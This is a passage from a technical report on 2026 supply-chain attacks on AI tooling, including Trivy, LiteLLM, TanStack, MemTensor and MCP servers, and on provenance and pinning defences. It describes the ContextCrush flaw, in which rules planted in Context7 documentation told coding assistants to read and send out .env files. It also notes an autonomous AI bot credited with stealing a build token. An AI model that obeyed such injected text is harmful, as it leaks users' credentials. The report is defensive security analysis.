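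ClawHub has this problem on a larger scale. One full-time reviewer spending an hour on each of the 25,504 skills it rated suspicious would need nearly 13 years, and new skills would keep arriving. Koc and colleagues interpret the rating as advice to review a skill before trusting it, which in practice leaves the decision to the user.

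## March to September 2026: compromised suppliers and what provenance checks prove

The malicious skills on ClawHub came from strangers, so a cautious user could avoid most of them by installing only well-known software. That precaution stopped being enough in March 2026, when a group called TeamPCP began breaking into the makers of trusted tools. It published malware under their names and used the credentials it stole from one maker to break into the next. The attacks started with Trivy, a free security scanner. Five days later they reached LiteLLM, a component of many AI tools, and through it a tool server on a developer's laptop.

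### How attackers took over a security scanner

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version. The build machine often holds cloud keys and publishing tokens that Trivy's code can read while it runs, so an attacker who controls Trivy can collect secrets from everyone who uses it this way.

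Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attackers got control:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, and stole a token with broad rights. The security company Upwind attributes this theft to an autonomous AI bot named hackerbot-claw.
2. On March 1, Trivy's team disclosed the theft and rotated its credentials, but missed some. The attackers kept access through the ones that still worked.
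3. On March 19, the attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a ready-made job that runs Trivy on GitHub Actions. They also used Trivy's own release process to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.
4. When a user's build ran the altered job, the malware collected secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. The real scan followed, so users saw the results they expected.

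A tag is a label that points to one commit, which is a saved state of the source code. Whoever controls a repository can move its tags to other commits. A company that had used the same version of `trivy-action` for a year could receive the attackers' code the next time it ran a build, without changing its own configuration.

The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original commit, so the history looked normal at first glance. They could not copy GitHub's signatures on the originals, so the replacements were unsigned, but users' builds ran them anyway. GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making the change. Aqua Security advises users to specify the commit's full hash instead of a tag, because a hash, unlike a tag, can't be moved to different code.

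Trivy's team removed the malicious files about three hours after the attack began. On March 22 the attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The attacks apparently did not affect Aqua's commercial product, because Aqua builds it on separate systems and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

The name TeamPCP appears in a comment in the malware. Aqua Security notes that the comment could have been planted to mislead, but finds the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier attacks.

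### What the stolen credentials opened

On GitHub's own build machines, the malware read a job's secrets from memory. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, SSH keys, Docker logins, database passwords and tokens for publishing packages. The attackers began using the stolen credentials that same day.

| Next victim | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Used a stolen AWS key from March 19 to copy data from its web hosting service |
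| Checkmarx, a security company | Entered its GitHub repositories on March 19 and published malicious tools by March 23 |
| Authors of npm packages | Used stolen npm tokens to spread a worm called CanisterWorm |
| LiteLLM | Published two malicious versions on March 24 |
| Telnyx, a communications company | Published malicious versions of its Python library soon afterwards |

The Commission had received the malicious Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The attackers used the stolen key to create a second one that would be harder to notice. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on March 24, five days later. By then the attackers had been inside an account that supported websites for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. An extortion group published the stolen data, about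 92 gigabytes compressed. As with Smithery, a single credential at a hosting service exposed many clients who had no part in the mistake.

The worm spread to at least 66 npm packages, according to Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP’s Five-Day Siege* (2026). A malicious package can steal another author's npm token, which lets the attackers add the worm to that author's packages.

Checkmarx had more trouble removing the intruders than Aqua did. According to Checkmarx (2026), the attackers copied data from its GitHub repositories on March 30, a week after the company discovered the break-in. On April 22 they published a second set of malicious tools, using credentials that had survived in a cache. On May 9 a malicious version of Checkmarx's plugin for the build system Jenkins appeared, and the company also traces that release to access gained in March.

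Both companies had rotated credentials promptly but missed some. A large software maker may have hundreds of keys and tokens, some in old build jobs or on employees' laptops, and attackers need only one that still works.

Checkmarx also reports that the malicious releases did not replace older, safe versions. This is hard to reconcile with *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), which reported on March 26 that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags of one Checkmarx GitHub Action. Wiz had already suspected this on March 23, in *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*. Checkmarx may have meant only the April releases. A customer who relied on an old tag in March should assume that the attackers' code ran.

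No complete count of victims exists. StepSecurity (2026) analyzed a set of leaked data and found exposed organizations on every major build service, including 1,064 on GitLab and 618 on GitHub Actions. The altered tags affected only GitHub Actions, so the GitLab users presumably ran the malicious scanner itself or one of the later packages. The AI company Mercor was the first victim to come forward, according to SANS ISC (2026).

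### LiteLLM and a tool server in Cursor

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. A company can run it as a gateway, which receives each request and forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider with the right API key. The gateway holds the keys for every provider the company uses, which is why DeepSource's *Your AI toolchain is now an attack surface* compares a break-in at LiteLLM to one at a password manager. LiteLLM is also a Python library that many AI tools depend on.

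LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three decisions that together let attackers use a compromised Trivy to compromise LiteLLM. The build did not specify a Trivy version. The tokens for publishing LiteLLM were static and stored in environment variables. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read publishing tokens it did not need. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the token theft.

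Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, present this as their current understanding, and the company hired Mandiant to confirm it. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* gives the same explanation.

On March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables, including any model providers' keys stored there.

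By then, warnings about Trivy had been public for at least four days. Even so, a developer at the AI company FutureSearch found the malware only because his computer froze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains how it got there:

1. FutureSearch had an old tool server of its own that depended on LiteLLM but did not specify a version.
2. The developer opened Cursor, which started the server with `uvx`, the Python equivalent of `npx`.
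3. `uvx` downloaded the newest LiteLLM, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.
4. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that runs every time Python starts. The file launched a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and launched a third, until the machine had about 11,000 processes.

The endless copying was a bug in the malware, and without it the developer would probably have noticed nothing. He did not call a tool or approve anything, and the attackers did not need to deceive a language model. This is a reported case of a tool server picking up malicious code in this way. The same could have happened in the September 2025 attack on Junon's npm packages, but nobody reported a case.

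FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that someone using the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account closed the public warning, while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with junk. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers also controlled the owner's account.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the servers and received the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, so it could hardly have blocked the package after 40. The download count also fits the longer period better, since LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

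PyPI also used these numbers to estimate how many users pin LiteLLM. The package normally gets about 258,000 downloads in 152 minutes. The malicious versions received 119,000, or 46% of that, so nearly half of installations apparently took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pins its dependency versions, was safe.

After the attack, FutureSearch moved to a hosted tool server so that a bad dependency could no longer reach users' files. The move does prevent that, and it also lets FutureSearch control which versions the server runs. But a bad dependency on a hosted server could read the credentials of everyone who connects to it, so a mistake by the operator can now do more harm.

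### Hostile instructions from a genuine server

An attacker can sometimes reach a trusted server's users without breaking into anything. Context7, a tool server from Upstash, gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Researchers at the security company Noma found that strangers could use Context7 to send instructions to other people's assistants, and named the flaw ContextCrush.

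Context7's Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainer add advice for AI assistants, such as which version of a function to prefer. Context7 delivered this text unfiltered with the documentation. An attacker could write a rule telling the assistant to read the `.env` file and send its contents to an outside address. When a developer asked for help with that library, the rule entered the model's context through a server the developer had good reason to trust. An assistant with permission to read files and run commands could then carry it out.

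NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists versions up to 2.1.2 as vulnerable. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports no confirmed attacks at the time of disclosure. Upstash added filtering, but this is unlikely to stop every attack, because the skill scanners Guo and colleagues tested often missed attacks written in plain English.

Context7's code and publisher were both genuine. The server fetched the harmful text as data while running, so neither pinning the package nor comparing hashes of the unchanged tool descriptions would have kept it out.

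### Commands that MCP's libraries run by design

In April 2026 the security company OX Security criticized the official MCP libraries for running any command they receive without checking it. To start a local server, a client reads a command from its configuration, such as the `npx` command for the email server, and the library runs it. If an application lets an outsider influence the configuration, for example through a web form for adding tool servers, the outsider can run commands on the application's machine.

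OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet and estimated that more than 200,000 were exposed, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* (2026). Over 32,000 code repositories depended on the affected software.

Anthropic, which had donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, declined to change the behavior, calling it "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. It told OX that running the command is an explicit part of how local servers work, and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The makers of FastMCP, a popular library for writing tool servers, also denied that this was a vulnerability. LangChain, which makes an AI application framework, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input.

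Anthropic's argument is reasonable when people write their own configuration. A program that starts other programs has to run commands, and a library cannot distinguish a user's command from an attacker's, although the developer of the web form can.

Thousands of developers had evidently not added the check, and OX argues that a safer default in one library would have protected all their users at once. The library could, for instance, refuse to run any program that isn't on a short list unless the developer explicitly allows it. This would stop an attacker from slipping in an arbitrary system command, but it would do little against a malicious package, because the list would have to include `npx`, which will download and run anything on npm.

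### From a signature to a verified build

After TeamPCP's attacks, many projects adopted provenance checks, which are meant to show where a package came from. The simplest is a signature. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, and users can verify them with a public key stored in its GitHub repository. But an attacker who controls the repository could replace the key along with the software, so LiteLLM recommends fetching the key from a specific commit, identified by its hash.

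A signature also requires the author to keep a secret key safe, and a publishing token is one more secret to steal. Newer systems do away with both. If the author of the email server from the first section used one to release version 1.0.1 on npm, it would work as follows:

1. The author starts a release job on GitHub Actions. GitHub gives the job an identity token, a signed statement, valid for a few minutes, that names the repository, the branch and the job.
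2. The job presents the token to npm. The author has already told npm to accept releases from this job, so npm lets it publish. The author does not need to store a publishing token anywhere. npm and PyPI call this trusted publishing.
3. The job also presents its identity to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid only briefly, and the job uses it to sign an attestation. This links the package's hash to the repository, the commit and the job that produced it.
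4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Nobody can quietly remove an entry, so the author can watch the log for releases they did not make.
5. The user's installer downloads the package, compares its hash with the one in the attestation, verifies the signature, and checks that the attestation names the repository the user expects.

The other steps are useful only with the last one, the step users most often lack. Without it, npm users installed the unattested versions of Nx in August 2025, and in March 2026 `uvx` installed a LiteLLM release that had not come from LiteLLM's build.

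npm and PyPI both support trusted publishing and attestations. PyPI accepts releases from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM's build ran on CircleCI, which is not on PyPI's list, so its developers had to move the publishing step to GitHub Actions to use the new system. Telnyx also switched to trusted publishing after its attack, according to Akamai (2026).

PyPI presents attestations as a signal that can help users notice an unusual release, rather than as a condition for installing one. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old, trusted release, which put people who pin a version number but not a hash at risk. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). It knew of no attack that had added files to old releases in this way.

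The official MCP Registry lags behind npm and PyPI on provenance. An author can log in to it from GitHub Actions without a stored password, but its documented checks establish only who controls a server's name, not which build produced the package. A user who finds a packaged server through the registry gets whatever protection npm or PyPI provides, if the client uses it. For a hosted server, the registry has only a network address, so there is no package to attest.

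### Malware with a valid attestation

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of popular libraries for building websites. One of the packages normally has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. All the malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid attestations.

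TanStack had followed the standard advice. Its developers did not publish from their own computers, and npm accepted releases from the project's build job. The attackers got in through that job, in a chain that Borecraft (2026) and Strobes describe:

1. An attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic job ran the outsider's code with more rights than it should have had, the same kind of mistake that had exposed Trivy.
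2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions keeps between jobs to save time.
3. Later, TanStack's genuine release job started on the project's main branch and loaded the poisoned cache.
4. The malicious code took the job's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages on npm.
5. The job's tests failed, so it skipped its own publishing step. By then the malware had already published.

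The whole burst of publishing took under seven minutes. The last packages appeared on npm six seconds before GitHub marked the job as failed.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, main branch and release job, because the malware ran inside that job. As Appwrite explains, npm received a valid request from a trusted publisher and could not determine which code inside the job had sent it. An attestation identifies the build that produced a package but does not establish that everything in the package came from the source code. A user who read every line of the commit named in the attestation would probably have found nothing wrong, because the malicious files were in the cache.

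Borecraft describes these attestations as meeting level 3 of SLSA's *Build* track. That overstates the protection TanStack had, because the shared cache let one job's code influence another, which level 3 is supposed to prevent.

TanStack could have stopped the attack by running its tests in a separate job without the right to request an identity token for publishing. LiteLLM is now dividing its build this way, with separate environments for tests, scans and publishing. PyPI recommends that a person approve each release before the publishing job starts. Approval would have helped TanStack only if the approved job did not load the poisoned cache. Otherwise, the person would have started the malware by approving a genuine release.

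Someone independent can also rebuild the package from the same commit and compare the result with the published version. Malware from a cache would show up as a difference. This works only if a project's builds give identical results each time, and many do not.

A public log is useful only if people read it. TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who reported it about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, according to devtake.

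The malware then spread to other projects. Borecraft counted at least 169 affected packages, including the Python library of the AI company Mistral and `guardrails-ai`, a library for checking AI output. Tool servers are much more likely to depend on these than on a website library.

Trend Micro describes another attack, on the Python package `elementary-data`, in which attackers made the project's own release process build and sign a malicious version. As in the TanStack attack, they did not have to forge a signature.

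### MemTensor: stolen tokens again in September

On September 23, attackers compromised two packages from MemTensor, whose MemOS software gives AI agents a long-term memory. One was a plugin that connects OpenClaw, the agent from the previous section, to MemTensor's memory service, and the other was `MemoryOS`, a Python library. Both run inside an agent and can read the same credentials as an MCP tool server, though neither is one.

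The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists three malicious versions of the plugin, 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, with clean versions in between. A Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), suggests the attackers were testing improvements to their malware. It reports that the malicious versions were released within about three and a half hours and that the attackers used a maintainer's GitHub account to add code to MemTensor's repository.

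The attackers used that access to change MemTensor's release jobs to send them the publishing tokens for npm and PyPI. The malware, called sckit, ran when the agent started and each time the agent looked something up in its memory, but not at installation, when many scanners check for malware. During each memory lookup, the plugin also passed the user's prompt to sckit, exposing any private information in it along with the keys.

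Sckit searched for npm and PyPI tokens, AWS keys, GitHub tokens, and keys for services such as Slack and Stripe. It could also insert itself into other packages, but in the first days nobody saw it spread beyond MemTensor. By the time The Hacker News reported on it, PyPI had blocked the Python package, but npm still offered the malicious plugin versions.

Six months after the LiteLLM compromise, attackers could still steal publishing tokens from a build and use them. Trusted publishing would have removed MemTensor's tokens, but someone who can change a project's release job can also make the job publish malware directly, and npm would add a valid attestation. The attestation would at least have pointed investigators to the malicious commit. To stop the release, MemTensor would have needed to require approval from a second person, using an account the attackers did not control.

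### Five failures and the checks that catch them

The table shows which provenance checks would catch each of five kinds of failure if the installer enforced signatures and attestations. Common installers generally don't enforce them by default.

| Failure | Author's signature | Publishing only from a verified build | Attestation | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A look-alike name | Only if the user knows the real author's key | No | Only if the user knows the real repository | No |
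| A stolen publishing password | Yes, if the thief lacks the signing key | Yes, because no password exists to steal | Yes, because the thief cannot produce one | Partly, because the release has no entry |
| A poisoned build | No, if the build does the signing | No | No | Only afterwards, if someone is watching |
| An author who turns hostile | No | No | No | No |
| A hosted server running code other than its repository | No | No | No | No |

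Provenance checks are best at stopping attackers from publishing with stolen credentials. Had these checks been enforced, attackers could not have published the malicious LiteLLM and Nx releases the way they did. This is a substantial benefit, because attackers stole publishing tokens in many of this period's attacks. However, the checks also give attackers a reason to target builds instead, as they did at TanStack.

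A look-alike package can have a valid attestation that names the attacker's repository, so the attestation helps only users who already know the correct repository. The MCP Registry could record the expected repository and build for each server, and clients could automatically check the attestation against that record.

Provenance checks cannot detect a hostile author, because the author did write and publish the code. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have released version 1.0.16 with a valid attestation. A reviewer could have used that attestation to find the commit that added the hidden copy, but it would not have stopped an email server that was already running.

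The user of a hosted server receives only its answers, so they have no code to compare with what the operator published. The operator can publish source code, sign it and attest to the build, then run something else at the address. Someone who breaks into the hosting platform can also make an honest operator's server run code that differs from its repository, as GitGuardian's researchers could have done at Smithery.

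### Waiting before installing

PyPI also recommends dependency cooldowns, a defense that works without provenance. The installer refuses any version less than a few days old, which leaves time for others to find malware first. The Python installer uv already supported cooldowns in April 2026, and PyPI announced a similar setting for pip, the standard installer.

The malicious releases in this period were mostly short-lived:

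| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| Checkmarx's KICS scanner on Docker Hub, April 22 | 28 minutes |
| Bitwarden's command-line password manager on npm, April 22 | 93 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 24 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4, March 19 | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Telnyx on PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Checkmarx's editor extensions on Open VSX, April 22 | 8 hours 14 minutes |
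| Checkmarx's Jenkins plugin, May 9 to 10 | 31 hours 22 minutes |

The Bitwarden figure comes from *TanStack and the provenance gap* (2026). Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users from every release in the table, although some distribution channels don't let users set a delay. It would also have protected FutureSearch's developer, who would not have had to judge whether LiteLLM was trustworthy. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook recommends seven days, and notes that a hash alone would not have helped someone installing LiteLLM that morning, because the malicious package matched its own published hash.

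Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore advises using a scanner for known vulnerabilities as well. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, an exception attackers may try to exploit.

If everyone waited before installing new releases, there would be fewer early victims to report malware. LiteLLM's malware, for example, was discovered because it crashed a user's machine. But security companies also scan new packages as they appear. A more serious weakness is that malware can go unnoticed for longer than the wait. npm offered the malicious `postmark-mcp` for about eight days, so a user who waited three days would still have received it.

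## August to November 2026: approved servers that change after installation

A provenance check or a waiting period protects users when they install a tool server, but the server can still change afterwards. Between August and November 2026, researchers measured how often that happens. They also found that pinning, the usual way to keep software from changing, often holds less of it constant than users expect.

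### Changes under an unchanged name

The largest of these studies is Kraishan's census of the official MCP Registry, published in September. The census covered 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version. For these, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and network addresses with those of the next.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
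| A silent change | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 36.4% |
| A network address on a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while their meaning or destination changes. Anyone can find such a change by comparing records, but nothing alerts existing users.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of these servers had rewritten theirs, perhaps only to correct a spelling mistake. These descriptions are catalogue blurbs of up to 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads.

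The 4.2% is more worrying. These 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host, and an attacker who took over the server author's account and redirected users would leave the same record. Kraishan does not claim any of the moves was malicious, and most were probably routine, such as a switch to another hosting company.

After a server moves to a new host, a client that looks the server up again will connect to the new host and send the user's keys there without any warning. Clients that saved the old address will keep calling a host that the server's author may have abandoned. Kraishan recommends requiring users to approve a server again whenever its host changes.

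### Changes the registry cannot record

Registry entries contain no tool definitions, because clients get those from the running server. So the email server's developer could rewrite the description of `search_messages`, or add a tool that deletes mail, and the registry would show at most a new version number. If the server is hosted, the registry might show no change at all.

Researchers have to run the servers to see these changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. New tool descriptions were among the most common changes. Most of these changes are presumably ordinary development, which makes a malicious one harder to notice.

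Registry operators could choose to store tool definitions, and Google Cloud's registry requires them. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, anyone who registers a server must submit its list of tools exactly as the server returns it. A client could compare that list with the one the server sends now. But someone would have to update the registered list with every legitimate change, or users would soon learn to ignore the mismatches.

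### Silent changes and weak code

Kraishan also obtained the source code of 14,353 servers and scanned it for eight kinds of weakness, using 31 text patterns. The scanner reported at least one severe problem in 11.1% of the servers. A person checked 294 of its findings and judged 56% correct. The scanner's reports of unpinned dependencies were correct 93% of the time, but its reports of places where an outsider could inject commands were correct only 17% of the time.

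After correction for these false alarms, about 7.6% of the servers had a severe problem. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper protection, for example because the author had switched off the login. The scanner found no tool poisoning, although it would have missed disguised instructions.

Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding. For example, if 10 in 100 servers without a silent change had a severe finding (odds of 1 to 9), about 25 in 100 servers with a silent change would have one.

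Several things could explain this association without silent changes causing weak code. Kraishan suspects that careless development leads to both. Program size could also contribute, because a larger program gives the scanner more text to match and its author more to revise. The comparison doesn't adjust for size, and it uses the scanner's raw findings, including false alarms.

Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign, because anyone can check for them without the source code. GitHub stars are a poor indicator. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings, although the most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest.

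### How quickly entries change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tracked the same registry for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28. Its author, Gautam Bharti, runs a commercial scanner of registry descriptions, so he has an interest in showing that they need regular checks. But he released the data and code behind the main results, which are fairly reassuring. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and only 3.3% had a new description. Over the whole period, 75.2% never changed.

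In the census, 51.1% of servers with several versions changed. Those that changed make up 21% of all 21,643 servers, close to the 24.8% that changed in the shorter study. The comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different periods and the shorter one counted a change to any field.

The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. Because the same servers kept changing, the share that changed in a month was a third of the 36% it would have been if different servers had changed each day.

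Servers change most often when they are new. Among servers that the study could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers per day to 6.9. Kraishan found that when a server changed, the first change typically came on the day it was published. Developers are probably correcting their first attempts. A server that a user reviews on its first day may well change later that day.

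### Addresses that a stranger could take over

In October, OX Security, which had criticized MCP's libraries in April, looked at where hosted servers run. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which OX's research lead wrote, covers 15,465 servers from five registries. Many shared a host, so there were 5,095 distinct host names. About 2.3% of these, or nearly 120, no longer led to a server. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

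An attacker could use one of those six as follows:

1. The author of a tool server runs it at an address on their own domain, and users save the address in their clients.
2. The author loses interest and stops paying for the domain.
3. The attacker registers the domain. As its new owner, the attacker can also obtain a valid certificate for encrypted connections.
4. The attacker starts a tool server at the old address. Any client that still has the address in its configuration connects and sends the user's key.

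If the server's name in the official registry contains the domain, the attacker could probably also pass the registry's ownership check and publish new versions under that name. OX does not report how many clients still call the six addresses, and there may be none.

OX also found that about 23 of the host names (0.45%) belonged to services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. A company that connects to a server at one of these host names may be sending its data to someone's home computer.

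Dead addresses are so common that users would hardly take one as a warning. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 hosted servers from Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Padilla searched the internet for MCP servers and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Many of those were probably temporary servers that a company had started for a single job. In either case, a server having once run at an address is weak evidence of what runs there now.

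### One release with 15 sets of dependencies

Users of local servers can at least pin the version they run, but James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that this may achieve little. Zorz reports that an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab started its tool servers with `uvx`, and each configuration entry specified an exact release or commit. One of these servers still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks.

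`uvx` used the looser list of dependencies in the package itself, not the project's lock file, and fetched whatever versions PyPI offered at the time. Twenty-three of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP library itself.

`uvx` keeps a copy of what it installs and usually reuses it, so most starts fetched nothing new. One server started 162 times in a week. Its stored copies included 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

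The malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A server that depends on such a package and rebuilds at a random time every 48 hours has roughly a 5% chance of rebuilding while the malware is available. If a company has 20 workstations that each run such a server and rebuild it independently, the chance that at least one installs the malware is about two in three.

Corelight's setup was common. The company reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation instructions for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public repository at each start, installation or build. Lagermann notified the people responsible. One vendor is now repackaging its server, and a company that hosts a marketplace for AI agents now covers the problem in its security review.

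The same weakness had already caused trouble without an attacker. On July 31, 2025, Zhao (2025) warned users of the proof-checking language Lean in *PSA* that if they had followed the recommended setup, all their MCP tools had stopped working. A few hours earlier, the `mcp` package for Python had made an incompatible change in a release numbered as a minor fix. `uvx` had installed that release for everyone who had not pinned their dependencies.

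In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the versions of 16 real servers and sent 59 of their tools the same requests repeatedly for eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently. Three of these changed when the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions, because the installer picked a newer release of a shared library. Only the wording of error messages changed, but malicious code could have arrived the same way.

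The other four tools depended on outside services. Three reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers gradually drifted from the originals. After 55 days, its answers had nothing in common with the originals by the researchers' measure.

To keep five servers from changing, Corelight then pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly instead of through `uvx`, and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and every time the installed packages matched the list from the first day.

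### Four things a user can pin

"Pinned" can refer to four different parts of a tool server, and each leaves something open:

| What the user fixes | How | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The release | An exact version in the start command | The packages it depends on |
| The dependencies | A lock file with hashes that the installer enforces | Outside services that the server calls |
| The tool definitions | A hash of each definition, checked whenever the server sends it | The code behind the tools |
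| The network address | The exact host name in the client's settings | The host's owner and all the code that runs there |

Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows that pinning a server to one release takes only a small edit. The user writes `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` instead of `some-mcp-server`, and version 1.2.4 is then not installed until the user changes the number. Pinning the server's version would not have stopped the malicious release of the `debug` package in September 2025, which reached servers through their dependencies.

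A dependency's version number is a weak guarantee, because whoever controls the site that hosts it may be able to change the files behind that number. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, recommends recording a hash of every file. The installer checks each file against its recorded hash before running anything, which protects users even if attackers break into PyPI or GitHub. Schütze works for Astral, the company that makes `uvx`, and Astral's lock files include these hashes. The hashes only help if the launcher reads the lock file, as Corelight's test showed.

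The same problem exists outside MCP. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* (2026) warns that many ordinary installation commands update the lock file and then install from it. In npm, `npm ci` follows the existing lock file strictly. Semgrep considers lock files most valuable after an attack, because they record exactly which versions each system had. An investigator who knew only the server's release number could not have worked out whether a malicious package had ever run on Corelight's workstation.

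*MCP-38* reports that in March 2026 clients still did not alert users to changed tool definitions, so the hash check that Invariant Labs had proposed a year earlier requires an extra program. One such program, mcpseal, starts the user's servers itself to inspect each definition before the client receives it. If a definition has changed, mcpseal blocks it and shows the old and new descriptions.

The check also flags harmless changes. If developers modify a third of their tools over time, as in the npm servers that Liu and colleagues studied, users will see many of these warnings and may start to approve them without reading. The checker is also one more program that users have to trust. The quick-start command for mcpseal, `uvx mcpseal init`, does not specify a version, so users who run it get the newest release.

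Pinning the host name would stop a client from silently following one of the 370 servers in the census to a new host. It would not protect the client if someone else took control of the old host, as with OX's six expired domains.

### The code behind a hosted server

Users of a hosted server can pin only its address and tool definitions, so the operator or an intruder can still replace all the server's code.

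The remaining option is to test how the server behaves. In the system Chen and colleagues propose, the user sends a trusted server a large set of test requests and stores the answers. Later the system repeats some of the requests and refuses to use the server if the answers differ too much.

The researchers tried this with an AI agent on 16 tasks. They replaced the servers behind some of its tools with altered ones that had identical descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 8 with a version of the check that looked for exact matches. The agent appeared to complete every task either way, so a user who looked only at whether the tasks were completed would not have noticed the switch.

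This protection requires many extra calls. In that run, the system made 8,412 test calls for 1,180 real ones, after using more than 150,000 calls to record and calibrate the trusted answers. It also missed two altered tools because none of the test requests touched the part that had changed. One of them calculated with a named table of numbers, but the automatic tests only asked for tables that did not exist.

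Testing a server's answers also cannot reveal whether it secretly copies the data while doing its job correctly. The `postmark-mcp` server would have passed such a test because its success message did not mention the hidden recipient. And a malicious operator who recognized the test requests could answer those honestly. A company that needs to know which code handles its keys has to run the server itself, which is possible only if the author publishes the code.

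### Old code and late fixes

Pinning keeps out security fixes as well as malware, as the flaw in `mcp-remote` showed. A more recent case is the MCP project's own Git server, whose `--repository` setting is supposed to confine it to a single code repository. Until release 2026.10.28, a specially placed file let the server out of that repository, as rulestack (2026) explains in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its --repository*.

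On the day Corelight froze its servers, 40 of the packages for one server were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched, according to Zorz, and some were important for security. A user who adopts a project's lock file doesn't get newer package versions until the project's author updates the file.

Semgrep answers that the problem is failing to plan upgrades, not lock files, since most package managers can update the whole file with one command. That is true, but somebody has to run the command and check that the server still works. A company with dozens of tool servers from different authors has to do this for each one.

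Scheduled review can limit the delay. Every night, Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities. If he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records what changed. This deals with old flaws quickly but offers little protection from a malicious new release, which will not be on any vulnerability list in its first hours.

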